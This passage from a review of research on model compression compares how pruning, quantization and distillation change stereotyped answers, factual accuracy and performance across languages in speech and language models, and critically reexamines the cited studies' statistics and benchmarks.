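Slyman and colleagues did not test pruning, so their results do not contradict the experiments in which heavy pruning harmed rare classes. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) compares pruning, quantization and distillation more directly, using versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. Pruning half of the weights more than doubled one gap between Black and Asian speakers. The effects of quantization fell between those of pruning and distillation, and depended on the number of bits and the exact method.

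The paper suggests that pruning removes weights needed for less common kinds of speech, while quantization rounds all the weights. This explanation is plausible but untested, and other results do not fit a simple ranking of methods. For example, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on speech models in which removing whole rows of weights reduced the measured bias.

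## Before-and-after tests of language models

Researchers who study compressed image classifiers often train dozens of networks, because two training runs give different results even without compression. Post-training compression of language models avoids this problem because researchers can compress a copy of one finished model, give both versions the same questions, and compare the answers one by one.

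### What two averages miss

Suppose a model gives stereotyped answers to 300 of 1,000 questions, and so do two compressed copies of it. The average is 30% in all three cases, but the copies can behave very differently:

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped before and after | 300 | 200 |
| Stereotyped only before | 0 | 100 |
| Stereotyped only after | 0 | 100 |
| Never stereotyped | 700 | 600 |

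Copy A answers just like the original, while copy B has changed 200 answers. If most of the new stereotyped answers concern one group and most of those that disappeared concern another, compression has made the model worse for the first group and better for the second. The average contains only the difference between the two kinds of flip:

change in average = share that became stereotyped − share that stopped being stereotyped

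Comparing a model's answers to each question before and after compression works best if the model always answers a question the same way, as it does when a program picks the most probable answer each time. A changed answer then comes from compression rather than chance. If the program picks answers partly at random, researchers have to ask each question several times. Both versions also have to answer every question. Heavily compressed models refuse more often or produce unusable text, and if researchers drop those cases, they compare averages over different questions.

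### Stereotyped answers and wrong answers

Several of these studies use BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social groups. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, illustrate its design with an example about a man and a woman at an engineering event. The question is which of them is the engineer. The ambiguous version of the text doesn't say, and the other version says that the woman is.

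| Model's answer | Text doesn't say | Text says it is the woman |
|---|---|---|
| The man | Wrong, stereotyped | Wrong, stereotyped |
| The woman | Wrong, not stereotyped | Right |
| Unknown | Right | Wrong, not stereotyped |

An error rate counts every wrong answer, while a stereotype score counts only some of them. If a model switches its answer from "the man" to "the woman" when the text doesn't say which is correct, it becomes less stereotyped but is still wrong. If it answers "unknown" to every question, it never gives a stereotyped answer, but it answers incorrectly whenever the text does give the answer.

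Other tests have no right answer. They check which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, so they measure only a preference.

### Flipped answers in 50 quantized models

Hua and colleagues started with 10 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They made five quantized versions of each, one with 8 bits per weight and four with 4 bits, and tested all 60 models on about 85,000 questions. Nine of the 13 test sets have fixed answer options. The other four require free text, which another model, Llama Guard 3, classifies as harmful or not.

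A permutation test compared the overall bias scores before and after quantization. If quantization had no effect, it wouldn't matter which answer in a pair came from which model. The test therefore randomly swapped answers within pairs 1,000 times and counted how often the resulting difference was as large as the real one.

By this test, 17.8% of the changes in overall scores were significant. After a correction for the number of tests, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the significant results, 11.4% were still significant. The significant changes went in both directions, with no general tendency towards more or less bias.

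Even where the overall score did not change significantly, 13% to 14% of answers flipped on two multiple-choice sets, and 21% flipped on FMT10K, a set of conversations designed to draw out biased replies.

The 21% figure is less reliable because it depends on the automatic judge. A graduate student checked the judge's decisions on three of the other free-text sets, but not on FMT10K. Of the judge's decisions that a pair of texts had changed between harmless and harmful, 64% were correct. This precision was 85% to 90% on short conversational replies, but 55% on justifications of biased claims and 40% to 50% on continuations of biased text.

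Hua and colleagues therefore treat the flip rates on the last two kinds of text as upper limits. But the judge also missed changes in about 12% of the pairs it called unchanged. If both overall rates applied to FMT10K, about 13 of the 21 flips in every 100 pairs would be real, and the judge would have missed about 9 others. The true rate would then still be close to 21%, but the pairs that changed would not all be ones the judge flagged. The 12% figure is probably too high for ordinary questions, because the student checked only questions on which the judge had reported at least one change. Free-text tests are still useful, because multiple-choice tests can miss some bias. Paxton and colleagues cite *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), in which quantized models could do well on multiple-choice bias tests but give more stereotyped answers when they wrote freely.

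The multiple-choice figures don't need a judge, but on many of the questions the models barely favored one answer over another. In one of the two sets, models match words such as "joy" and "agony" with social groups, and they were highly uncertain about 99% of their answers. The other set is the ambiguous half of BBQ, where the correct answer is "unknown" but the scoring method gave it almost no probability. The models were typically split almost evenly between the two people in the question, so most flips changed the stereotype score without changing the error rate.

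### Uncertain answers flip most

Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it spreads the probability evenly across all options. They called an answer uncertain if its entropy was above 0.66 and confident if it was below 0.33. The table gives the share of answers that changed after quantization.

| Test set | Uncertain | In between | Confident |
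|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| Polarizing questions with a "cannot answer" option | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| StereoSet (continuing a text) | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Predicting loan defaults | 11% | 0% | 0% |

An even split between two of three options has an entropy of 0.63, so many BBQ questions with a nearly even split fall in the middle column. That may be why BBQ's rate in that column is so high.

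This agrees with the results for image classifiers, where pruning mostly changed predictions that were already uncertain. To test whether uncertainty causes flips, Hua and colleagues retrained the smallest model to be more or less certain about BBQ questions, then quantized it. More answers flipped when they had made the model less certain. The retraining may have changed other things too, so this is good but not conclusive evidence.

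About 2% of the overall scores changed significantly with 8-bit quantization, compared with 9% to 13% with the four 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently less affected. Quantization changed 2% of the scores of one model with 7 billion weights, but 7% and 9% of the scores of two models with 8 billion.

### Groups that move in opposite directions

The most striking figures from Hua and colleagues are an 18.6-point rise in biased answers about men and a 14.1-point fall in biased answers about short people. The paper's introduction attributes this range to a single model, but the rise comes from a 4-bit version of the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and the fall from a 4-bit version of the largest, Qwen 2.5 14B. More detailed results from BBQ put them in context:

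| Quantized models | Group | Questions | Answers that flipped | Net change in biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version of Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Men | 732 | 39.1% | +18.6 points |
| One version of Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Women | 1,664 | 35.0% | +17.0 points |
| All versions of Qwen 2.5 14B | Short people | 64 | 25.9% | −10.3 points |
| All versions of Qwen 2.5 14B | Nigerians | 40 | 27.0% | +11.0 points |
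| All 50 | Men | 732 | 16.1% | +1.6 points |

The small model's bias about women rose almost as much as its bias about men, so the 18.6-point rise is weak evidence that it treats the sexes unequally. The larger model's results are better evidence of uneven effects, because the results for two groups shifted in opposite directions and neither shift's 95% interval includes zero. However, those groups have only 64 and 40 questions, and Hua and colleagues listed them because their shifts were the largest.

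The average can change little even when many answers change. In the last row of the table, which covers all 50 models, about 8.9% of answers about men became biased and 7.2% stopped being biased, a net change of only 1.6 points.

Wu and colleagues found similar cancellation with pruning. They used WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to a worker such as a nurse or a sheriff, and measured how often a model preferred the version that fits the stereotype. After they removed 15% of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B, it preferred that version about 7 percentage points more often in sentences with male pronouns and about 9 points less often in those with female pronouns.

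The largest shifts were for single occupations. Setting two of every four weights to zero in the same model reduced its preference for the stereotype on sentences about female secretaries from 71.9% to 18.8%, a fall of 53.1 points (95% interval 14.1 to 77.7). The overall score fell by only 2.2 points. If the ideal is an even split, the pruned model was further from it on these sentences than the original.

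On questions about people with Down's syndrome, another model, Qwen 3 8B, had a stereotype score 37.5 points higher after 10% of its layers were removed. The interval runs from a fall of 17.3 points to a rise of 74.4, so this result doesn't establish that removing the layers raised the score.

Choosing the largest of many shifts also exaggerates the effect. If compression had no effect on any of 40 occupations, but measurement error typically moved each result by 10 points, the largest apparent shift would usually be about 24 points. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger claims about single groups would require an analysis that accounts for this selection. The shifts by pronoun are more reliable because there are only two groups, each with many more sentences.

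### Well-known facts lose more than rare ones

Wu and colleagues also measured accuracy on factual questions, using three models with 8 to 9 billion weights and 35 compression settings for each. Their main test set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions. They divided these into three equal groups by how often people view the Wikipedia page of the person or thing each question is about. They calculated the share of the original accuracy that remained in each group after compression.

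In 104 of the 105 combinations of model and setting, compressed models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on facts about obscure subjects than on facts about famous ones. Accuracy on famous subjects started much higher, so it also fell by more percentage points. Compression therefore does not always harm rare cases most, whether the loss is measured in relative or absolute terms.

The size of the effect depended on the compression method. With three common kinds of 4-bit quantization, the share of accuracy the model kept on each group was within 5.3 points of the share it kept overall. With pruning that zeroes half the weights in every small block, the share kept on obscure facts was 23 to 40 points above the overall share. The pattern was less consistent on a second test set, Head-to-Tail, where the model kept a larger share of its accuracy on obscure facts in 82 of 105 combinations.

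One possible explanation is lucky guessing. Wu and colleagues count an answer as right if it contains the reference answer anywhere. A model that knows nothing about an obscure footballer may still guess the right country. If compression destroys knowledge but leaves the model able to guess, guesses will protect the group that depends on them most. In this invented example, compression destroys half of what the model knows about each group:

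| | Famous subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right through knowledge, before | 48% | 6% |
| Right through luck, before | 2% | 6% |
| Accuracy before | 50% | 12% |
| Right through knowledge, after | 24% | 3% |
| Right through luck, after | 2% | 6% |
| Accuracy after | 26% | 9% |
| Share of original accuracy kept | 52% | 75% |

The model has lost the same proportion of its knowledge about both groups, but obscure subjects seem to have held up much better.

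Paired results from Head-to-Tail give this idea some support. Wu and colleagues also counted how many of the original model's right answers became wrong. Obscure subjects kept more of their accuracy than famous ones in 82 of the 105 combinations, but famous subjects lost a larger share of their original right answers in only 48. In about a third of the combinations, therefore, obscure subjects must have gained proportionally more new right answers. Lucky guessing would have this effect, because a compressed model loses some lucky guesses and makes new ones.

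On PopQA, however, models lost a larger share of their right answers about famous subjects than about less famous ones in 93 of 105 combinations. Luck alone doesn't easily explain this, since lucky guesses should be at least as easy to lose as answers the model had learned. Researchers could estimate how many right answers are lucky by replacing the names in the questions with invented ones and counting how often the model's answers still match the original reference answers.

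This result and the one from the chest X-ray experiments also concern different kinds of rarity, so both can be correct. The language model may never have learned a fact about an obscure person, whereas the X-ray networks had at least partly learned to recognize the rare diseases.

Even mild compression changed many individual answers. On PopQA, 4-bit quantization of Llama 3.1 8B made 22.3% of its previously right answers wrong. The model's median confidence in the new wrong answers was between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how well known the subject was. Wu and colleagues had adjusted the confidence scores so that 0.60 should mean a 60% chance of being right. Users therefore cannot rely on low confidence to reveal which answers compression has made wrong.

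### An older disagreement about stereotypes

Two papers seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias* (Gonçalves and Strubell, 2023) found that 8-bit quantization and distillation mostly reduced stereotyping. *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness* (Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues, 2023) concluded that compression can make models less fair.

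Both studied BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller and older than today's chat models, and both used CrowS-Pairs. This test presents pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which fits a stereotype, and counts how often the model finds that one more probable. A score of 50% means no preference. For the three English models that both papers quantized, their scores after quantization are identical:

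| Model | Gender, before → after | Race, before → after | Religion, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 57.3 → 57.3 | 62.3 → 62.1 | 62.9 → 46.7 |
| BERT large | 55.7 → 50.4 | 60.4 → 63.1 | 67.6 → 55.2 |
| RoBERTa base | 60.2 → 53.6 | 63.6 → 58.5 | 60.0 → 49.5 |

On this measure, the papers' quantization results do not conflict. The conflict comes from two practical tasks that only Ramesh and colleagues tested. In one, models rated the toxicity of online comments, to test whether they would rate a harmless comment that mentions a social group as more toxic than a toxic comment that doesn't. In the other, models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, once in African American English and once in standard American English. The two versions mean the same thing, so if the answers differ, one must be wrong.

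| | Original | Quantized | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base: harmless comment rated above toxic one | 6.6% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| BERT base: pairs with conflicting answers | 327 | 374 | 402 |
| RoBERTa base: harmless comment rated above toxic one | 5.3% | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| RoBERTa base: pairs with conflicting answers | 343 | 322 | 346 |

Quantization barely affected the toxicity ratings, and its effect on the sentence pairs differed between the models. Distillation did more harm, especially to the toxicity ratings.

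Gonçalves and Strubell report a CrowS-Pairs race score of 47.0 for DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT, while Ramesh and colleagues report 61.0, perhaps because they tested different versions.

A score near 50% can also be a sign of damage, because a model that has lost most of its ability in English will rate both sentences about equally likely. Gonçalves and Strubell found something similar on StereoSet, which includes unrelated continuations to check language ability. Distillation reduced stereotyping but also made the models much worse at avoiding the unrelated continuations.

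### Why two bias scores can move apart

In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found the same divergence in newer models. They tested four models with 8 to 14 billion weights in seven quantized forms. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B with its 3-bit version.

| Test | Original | 3-bit | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), accuracy | 63.1 | 42.6 | 100 |
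| Preference for the stereotyped sentence (RedditBias) | 73.4 | 66.7 | 50 |
| Stereotype score in answers to ambiguous questions (BBQ) | 3.8 | 13.0 | 0 |

The preference score improved, but the model's answers became more stereotyped. Marcuzzi and colleagues traced the improved score to a fall in the probability that quantized models gave to both kinds of sentence. The models had become less certain about language in general, which moved the score towards 50% without making them less biased. The large fall in general knowledge supports this explanation.

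On WinoBias sentences, where the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, the accuracy gap between male and female pronouns generally changed by less than 3 points after compression. Quantization tended to widen the gap between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict one, so the models made more stereotyped errors.

Their evidence of unfair decisions is weaker. In one test, models predicted from short descriptions whether people had high incomes, and the researchers compared the shares of men and women who got a positive prediction. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 6.1 percentage points before compression. With one quantization method, it was 0.2 points at 4 bits and 13.8 at 8 bits. The 8-bit version is compressed less and should not do more damage, so these swings are probably due to the small size of the test, which had 200 prompts. The researchers also ran each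 model only once and discarded refusals and empty answers, which became more common after quantization.

### When compression changes how often a model says "unknown"

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three chat models at five levels of precision on 12,148 ambiguous questions from BBQ. They asked each question five times, with a little randomness in the answers. They then took the questions to which the 16-bit model never gave a stereotyped answer, and counted how many got at least one after quantization.

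| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

The original model gave no stereotyped answers to these questions, so their scores could not improve. Asking the original model again would also produce a few stereotyped answers, but this effect can account for at most the 0.1% to 0.9% found at 8 bits. The increases at 4 and 3 bits are therefore mostly due to compression.

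Changes in the opposite direction also occurred. On questions to which the original models always gave the stereotyped answer, the 3-bit models did so only 71% of the time. Rath and Maliakkal argue that quantized models lose the ability to withhold judgment and fall back on stereotypes. Their averages support the first part of this better than the second:

| Answer to ambiguous questions | 16 bits | 3 bits |
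|---|---|---|
| Unknown (right) | 76.4% | 63.1% |
| Stereotyped (wrong) | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The other person (wrong) | 6.1% | 12.7% |

The bottom row is the remainder after subtracting the two published averages. The error rate rose by about 13 points, and the extra errors were split almost evenly between the stereotyped answer and the other person. The stereotyped share of all wrong answers fell from 74% to 66%. The models gave more stereotyped answers because they made more errors, not because they favored the stereotype more strongly when they chose a person.

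Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was a poor guide to these changes. At 3 bits it rose by 27.5% for Qwen and 10.2% for Mistral, but Mistral developed new stereotyped answers on about three times the share of questions. Wu and colleagues cite a companion paper by Rath and Maliakkal, *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, among studies that found newly amplified stereotypes or shifts in opposite directions for different groups after compression.

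Paxton and colleagues found that quantization can also make models say "unknown" more often. They tested 10 models from three families, with 135 million to 12 billion weights, each in five quantized forms. They used both halves of BBQ, so they could tell when "unknown" was right and when a model was ignoring an answer in the text.

In 26 of the 50 cases, the quantized model gave fewer biased answers than the original. In 20 of those 26, it also more often said "unknown" when the text contained the answer. The clearest case was an 8-bit version of SmolLM2 1.7B. Its rate of biased answers fell by 15.1 points, while its rate of wrong "unknown" answers rose by 16.0 points and its rate of correct ones rose by 11.3. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 43.3% to 42.9%. The model had become less useful when the text gave the answer, which the bias score alone would not show.

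A 4-bit version of Qwen3 1.7B changed in the opposite way. It gave more biased answers and fewer wrong "unknown" answers in all 11 of BBQ's categories.

Paxton and colleagues then took the questions that a model had answered "unknown" and removed that option, so that the model had to choose a person. The 4-bit models' choices in each category typically differed from the originals' by about one percentage point. Quantization to 4 bits thus seems to affect how readily a model declines to answer more than whom it chooses when it can't decline.

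The wording of the prompt made a large difference. For questions that included the "unknown" option, Paxton and colleagues used five differently worded prompts for the same task, and the figures above for those questions are averages over all five. The rate of biased answers moved in the same direction with every prompt in only 14 of the 50 cases. About 3 cases would agree by chance if each prompt were equally likely to raise or lower the rate, so some of the effects are consistent. But in the other 36 cases, whether quantization seemed to make a model more or less biased depended on the wording. Even for SmolLM2, where the direction never changed, the fall in biased answers ranged from 3 points with one prompt to 32 with another.

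## Comparisons across languages, with benchmarks and human ratings

The tests in the previous section used English questions, but many of the same models also serve speakers of other languages. Compression matters especially for speakers of languages with little text online, because they often have less computing power and so are more likely to depend on a compressed model. The model has also learned from less text in their language, so it usually handles that language worse even before compression. Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker called this combination the "low-resource double bind" in a 2021 paper on pruned translation models. According to Marchisio and colleagues' summary of that paper, pruning preserved translation quality on common sentences but disproportionately affected rare ones.

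The amount of training data can differ greatly between languages. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) report in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* that Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent archive of web pages and English 42.6%. The four models they tested also split a Lithuanian sentence into 1.7 to 2.1 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as its English translation, so the same text takes more computing to process in Lithuanian.

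### Automatic scores and human ratings

Marchisio and colleagues tested four models from the company Cohere: Command R+ with 103 billion weights, Command R with 35 billion, and two Aya 23 models with 35 and 8 billion. The automatic tests included knowledge questions, mathematics, translation and reading comprehension, and covered 10 languages for the Command models and up to 23 for Aya. Human raters judged only Command R+, in five languages, and saw each pair of answers in shuffled order.

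The table gives the results at 4 bits. The Korean automatic average leaves out mathematics, and the English one leaves out translation.

| Language | Automatic tests | Human raters, harder prompts | Human raters, easier prompts | GPT-4 as judge, harder prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.3% | −16.6% | −9.4% | −10.5% |
| Spanish | −0.5% | −4.6% | −1.4% | −16.6% |
| Japanese | −1.7% | −16.0% | +2.6% | −15.3% |
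| Korean | −0.6% | −4.6% | −8.0% | −5.8% |
| English | −2.0% | −7.4% | −10.0% | not reported |

The human ratings suggest damage that the benchmarks missed, as Marchisio and colleagues conclude, but the two percentages measure different things. The automatic figure is the relative fall in a benchmark score. The human figure is based on how often raters preferred the quantized model's answer, compared with the 50% expected if the two models were equally good. A figure of −16% means that they preferred it 42% of the time. If every quantized answer were slightly worse than the original, the human figure could be −100%, even though users might hardly notice the difference. The Japanese result therefore does not show that the loss of quality was nearly ten times as large as the benchmarks found.

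The ratings are also imprecise. With only 150 prompts, chance could move a single figure by up to about 16 points in either direction. The French and Japanese results on the harder prompts are at the edge of that range, and the Spanish and Korean results are well inside it. The average over the four languages, −10.5%, is stronger evidence of damage. Differences between languages are much less certain. On the easier prompts, Japanese raters preferred an 8-bit version to the original by 12%, which is hard to explain except as noise.

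### Whether non-Latin scripts suffer most

The paper also concludes from the automatic scores that quantization harms languages in non-Latin scripts most. With the simplest 4-bit method, the 103-billion-parameter model's scores fell by an average of 1.9% in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese and 0.7% in five European languages. With the better 4-bit method, whose output the raters judged, the losses were 0.7% and 0.4%.

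The human ratings don't fit the claim. French had the largest fall of any language on the harder prompts. French and Spanish together fell by 10.6%, compared with 10.3% for Japanese and Korean, and French and Spanish also did worse on the easier prompts.

Even the automatic scores can't separate the effect of script from that of training data. Cohere has not published its training data, so Marchisio and colleagues used a public collection of web text as a stand-in. That collection has 433 gigabytes of Spanish and 318 of French, but 57 of Arabic, 39 of Chinese and 26 of Korean. The amount of text in each language accounted for 63% of the variation in losses between languages under the simplest 4-bit method and 24% under a mild 8-bit one.

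Some results suggest that the main difference is between English and all other languages. On reading comprehension, the 4-bit version of the smallest Aya model lost 4.2% of its score in English, an average of 8.1% in other Latin-script languages and 9.1% in non-Latin-script languages. The losses in Turkish (13.8%) and Italian (11.2%), both written in Latin script, were larger than the loss in Chinese (8.3%). Quantizing Command R to 4 bits lowered its mathematics score by 17.3% in Chinese, 16.7% in German and 2.2% in English. The 103-billion-parameter model was an exception, losing slightly more in mathematics in English than in the other languages.

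### Small models at 4 bits

Models that people run on a phone or a cheap laptop are much smaller. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested two of Google's Gemma 4 models and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models at 4 bits in eight languages. The test was MMLU-ProX Lite, a set of knowledge and reasoning questions with ten options each, so guessing gets about 10% right. The table gives accuracy before and after quantization in five of the languages.

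| Language | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3.5 2B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.3 → 52.4 | 65.5 → 61.2 | 50.3 → 44.9 | 66.0 → 66.2 |
| Russian | 51.4 → 44.7 | 58.5 → 52.9 | 23.6 → 7.5 | 61.2 → 62.8 |
| Arabic | 36.9 → 36.2 | 48.6 → 37.2 | 34.7 → 27.2 | 55.4 → 52.7 |
| Hindi | 49.2 → 44.9 | 56.8 → 52.9 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
| Swahili | 35.9 → 30.4 | 49.2 → 42.0 | 11.1 → 1.2 | 29.9 → 23.0 |

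Swahili lost an average of 7.4 points, the most of the eight languages, although it uses the Latin script. English lost 3.6. For other languages, the loss depended on the model. Arabic lost 11.4 points in one Gemma model and 0.7 in the other, so a developer needs to test the particular model to find out which languages are at risk.

A score well below 10% can't come from ignorance alone, because guessing would score higher. Soualhi checked the answers and found that the quantized models often failed to give a valid option. But both Qwen models were already far below chance in Hindi before quantization, so their Hindi results can't be used to measure its effect. The smaller Qwen model's steep falls in Russian and Swahili may also partly reflect invalid answers. Without that model, the average loss is 6.5 points in Swahili and 3.0 in English.

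Soualhi used a method that needs no calibration data. English calibration text therefore can't explain the gap, which must come from the models themselves.

### Fewer bits and less common languages

The gaps become much larger below 4 bits. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) tested five models on translation between English and 55 other languages. They scored the translations with COMET, a program that predicts how humans would rate them. When they quantized Qwen3-8B to 2 bits, its translations from English into French and Japanese lost about 2 points, while those into Bengali and Malayalam lost about 17. Marie and Fujita point out that COMET's scale varies by language, but the scale alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

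Across their tests, the languages that scored lowest before quantization generally lost the most. Wu and colleagues found the opposite for facts about obscure subjects. Japanese lost little despite its script, which is further evidence that training data matters more than script.

Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, measured perplexity after 3-bit quantization of two models with about 3 billion weights. The calibration data was English. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, where lower is better:

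| Language | Original | 3-bit | 3-bit ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.7 | 18.6 | 1.35 |
| Spanish | 9.5 | 15.2 | 1.60 |
| Russian | 5.9 | 12.5 | 2.12 |
| Hindi | 4.5 | 12.3 | 2.73 |
| Korean | 8.0 | 27.9 | 3.49 |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 34.9 | 4.37 |

According to the paper's abstract, compression does two to four times as much damage in other languages as in English, but the range depends on how the damage is compared. Perplexity rose by 35% in English. The percentage rise in other languages was between 1.7 times that, for Spanish, and nearly ten times, for Arabic, where perplexity rose by 337%. The range is narrower, 1.2 to 3.2, if the ratio of perplexity after compression to perplexity before it is calculated for each language and divided by the English ratio.

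Quantization lowered the same model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 64.7% to 41.8% in English, from 52.1% to 30.7% in Japanese and from 50.0% to 28.1% in Korean. The drop in percentage points was slightly larger in English, but the questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The quantized model kept 42% of its advantage over guessing in English, 21% in Japanese and 12% in Korean.

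### Tokens that a quantized model can no longer produce

Quantization can also remove tokens from a model's usable vocabulary. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, calls a token silenced if no input can make it the model's top choice.

The cause lies in the network's last step, the output head, which is a table with one row of numbers for each token. The rest of the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h. To score a token, the output head multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in h and adds the results. The simplest way to generate text is to always pick the token with the highest score.

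If each row is a point in space, the outline of all the points is like a rubber sheet stretched around them. A token at a corner of the outline can get the highest score, because some h points in its direction. A token inside the outline can't score higher than every other token, because its row is a weighted average of other rows. Its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so for any h, at least one of those tokens scores at least as high.

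Rounding moves the points onto a grid, which can push a corner inside the outline or put two tokens on the same spot. Suppose two rare tokens have the rows (0.32, 0.11) and (0.28, 0.09). With a step of 0.1, both become (0.3, 0.1). They then get identical scores for every h, so neither can ever score highest alone. Almost all the silenced tokens that Pappalardo found came from collisions like this. A program that breaks ties in a fixed order could still produce one token from each group of identical rows, but this would recover at most 5 of the 834 tokens that Qwen2.5-0.5B lost at 8 bits.

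The losses in that model were very uneven across scripts. The last column counts every token silenced by at least one of the tested settings, which ranged from 8 bits down to 2.

| Script | Tokens in vocabulary | Silenced at 8 bits | Silenced in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 94,739 | 12 | 266 (0.3%) |
| Chinese | 25,514 | 89 | 603 (2%) |
| Arabic and Persian | 3,974 | 22 | 370 (9%) |
| Korean | 3,594 | 0 | 964 (27%) |
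| Hebrew | 3,183 | 12 | 382 (12%) |
| Thai | 2,550 | 550 | 578 (23%) |

Rounding most easily merges the rows of rare tokens, because training seldom adjusts those rows, so they stay short and close together. The typical Thai row has a length of 0.30, compared with 0.46 for the whole vocabulary.

There is little sign that this hurts Thai users at 8 bits. Pappalardo searched Wikipedia articles in 34 languages and found that the program that splits text into tokens never used the silenced ones, and built the same words from other tokens instead. The model's accuracy on Thai reading questions didn't fall either, although the questions were multiple-choice and hardly required it to write Thai. Many quantized models avoid the problem by keeping the output head at 16 bits, but models in GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers, have a quantized head.

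At 3 bits, rounding merged the rows for single digits in GPT-2, an old English model, and in 52 places the quantized model could not produce a digit that the original had got right. The evidence on languages comes from only one multilingual vocabulary, which three sizes of Qwen2.5 share. The middle size lost no additional tokens at 8 bits. A developer who quantizes the output head can quickly count the lost tokens by script, but this count doesn't measure how well the model writes a language.

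### Studies that found little or no harm

Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, seem to contradict these results. They quantized Llama 3.3 70B to about 4, 3 and 2 bits with a method that stores the more important weights more precisely. They identified those weights using calibration text in English, Norwegian or Malayalam, and tested every version in English and Norwegian. Accuracy declined only slightly as the files shrank from 131 gigabytes to as little as 23, and the language of the calibration text made no significant difference.

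This result doesn't establish what the title claims. The statistical tests compared models calibrated in different languages. To reveal disproportionate harm, they would have needed to compare the loss in Norwegian with the loss in English. The result is better evidence that Norwegian users of this model don't need Norwegian calibration data.

Several differences make the mild losses unsurprising. The model has about 20 times as many weights as the ones Thomas tested, and larger models usually lose less. At 4 bits, Marie and Fujita found losses of up to 5 COMET points in a model with 1.7 billion weights, but rarely more than one point in models with 32 and 70 billion. They also found the smallest losses with the family of methods that Borgersen and Goodwin used. Norwegian is closely related to English, and nobody tested the model in Malayalam. No human raters took part, and the multiple-choice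 test could not detect the invalid answers that Soualhi found, because it forced the model to pick a valid option.

Even a large model can get much worse in some languages when compressed. Marie and Fujita tested the same 70-billion-parameter model with another 4-bit method, and its score for translation into English fell by 0.9 points from Polish and by 6.2 points from Zulu.

At 8 bits, losses are often negligible even in smaller models. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) tested three models on five tests in Bangla (Bengali). Qwen2.5-7B's scores changed by less than one percentage point on every test, and Llama 3.1 8B lost at most 2.5 points. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 44.0% to 18.8% on a test of common sense, a relative loss of 57%.

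That collapse is weak evidence about quantization. The new score is below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests a broken or mismatched model. The quantized version's name, gpt-oss-20b-ShiningValiant3, suggests that someone trained it further before quantizing it. Most gpt-oss weights are already at about 4 bits, so an 8-bit version should lose very little. Hossain and colleagues did not run the tests in English, so even the reliable results can't show whether Bangla loses more than English.

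### Calibration data in more languages

Calibration data is usually in English, but a developer can change it without retraining the model. *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) compared eight calibration sets of equal size at 4 bits, using two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ. GPTQ rounds the weights in order, adjusts the remaining ones to offset each error, and uses the calibration data to estimate which errors matter. AWQ uses the data to find the weights that receive the strongest signals, then scales them so that rounding affects them less.

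The table gives perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B. Plain rounding uses no calibration data.

| Language | Original | Plain rounding | GPTQ, English data | GPTQ, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| French | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Swahili | 6.5 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Igbo | 7.6 | 10.2 | 12.7 | 9.7 |
| Hausa | 11.0 | 15.7 | 19.0 | 14.3 |
| Average of ten languages | 15.8 | 19.6 | 21.6 | 18.1 |

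When calibrated on English data, GPTQ did worse than plain rounding in every language in the table except English. The method had apparently adjusted the weights in ways that suited English but hurt the other languages. Calibrating on all ten languages removed about 61% of the average rise in perplexity without worsening the results for English.

Calibrating in a single language was less dependable. Swahili data, which the researchers had machine-translated, gave worse results than English data even in Swahili. With AWQ, the choice of language changed average perplexity very little, by at most about 0.35. AWQ's average was suspiciously lower than the original model's, possibly because the researchers measured the two differently, so the 61% is only a rough estimate.

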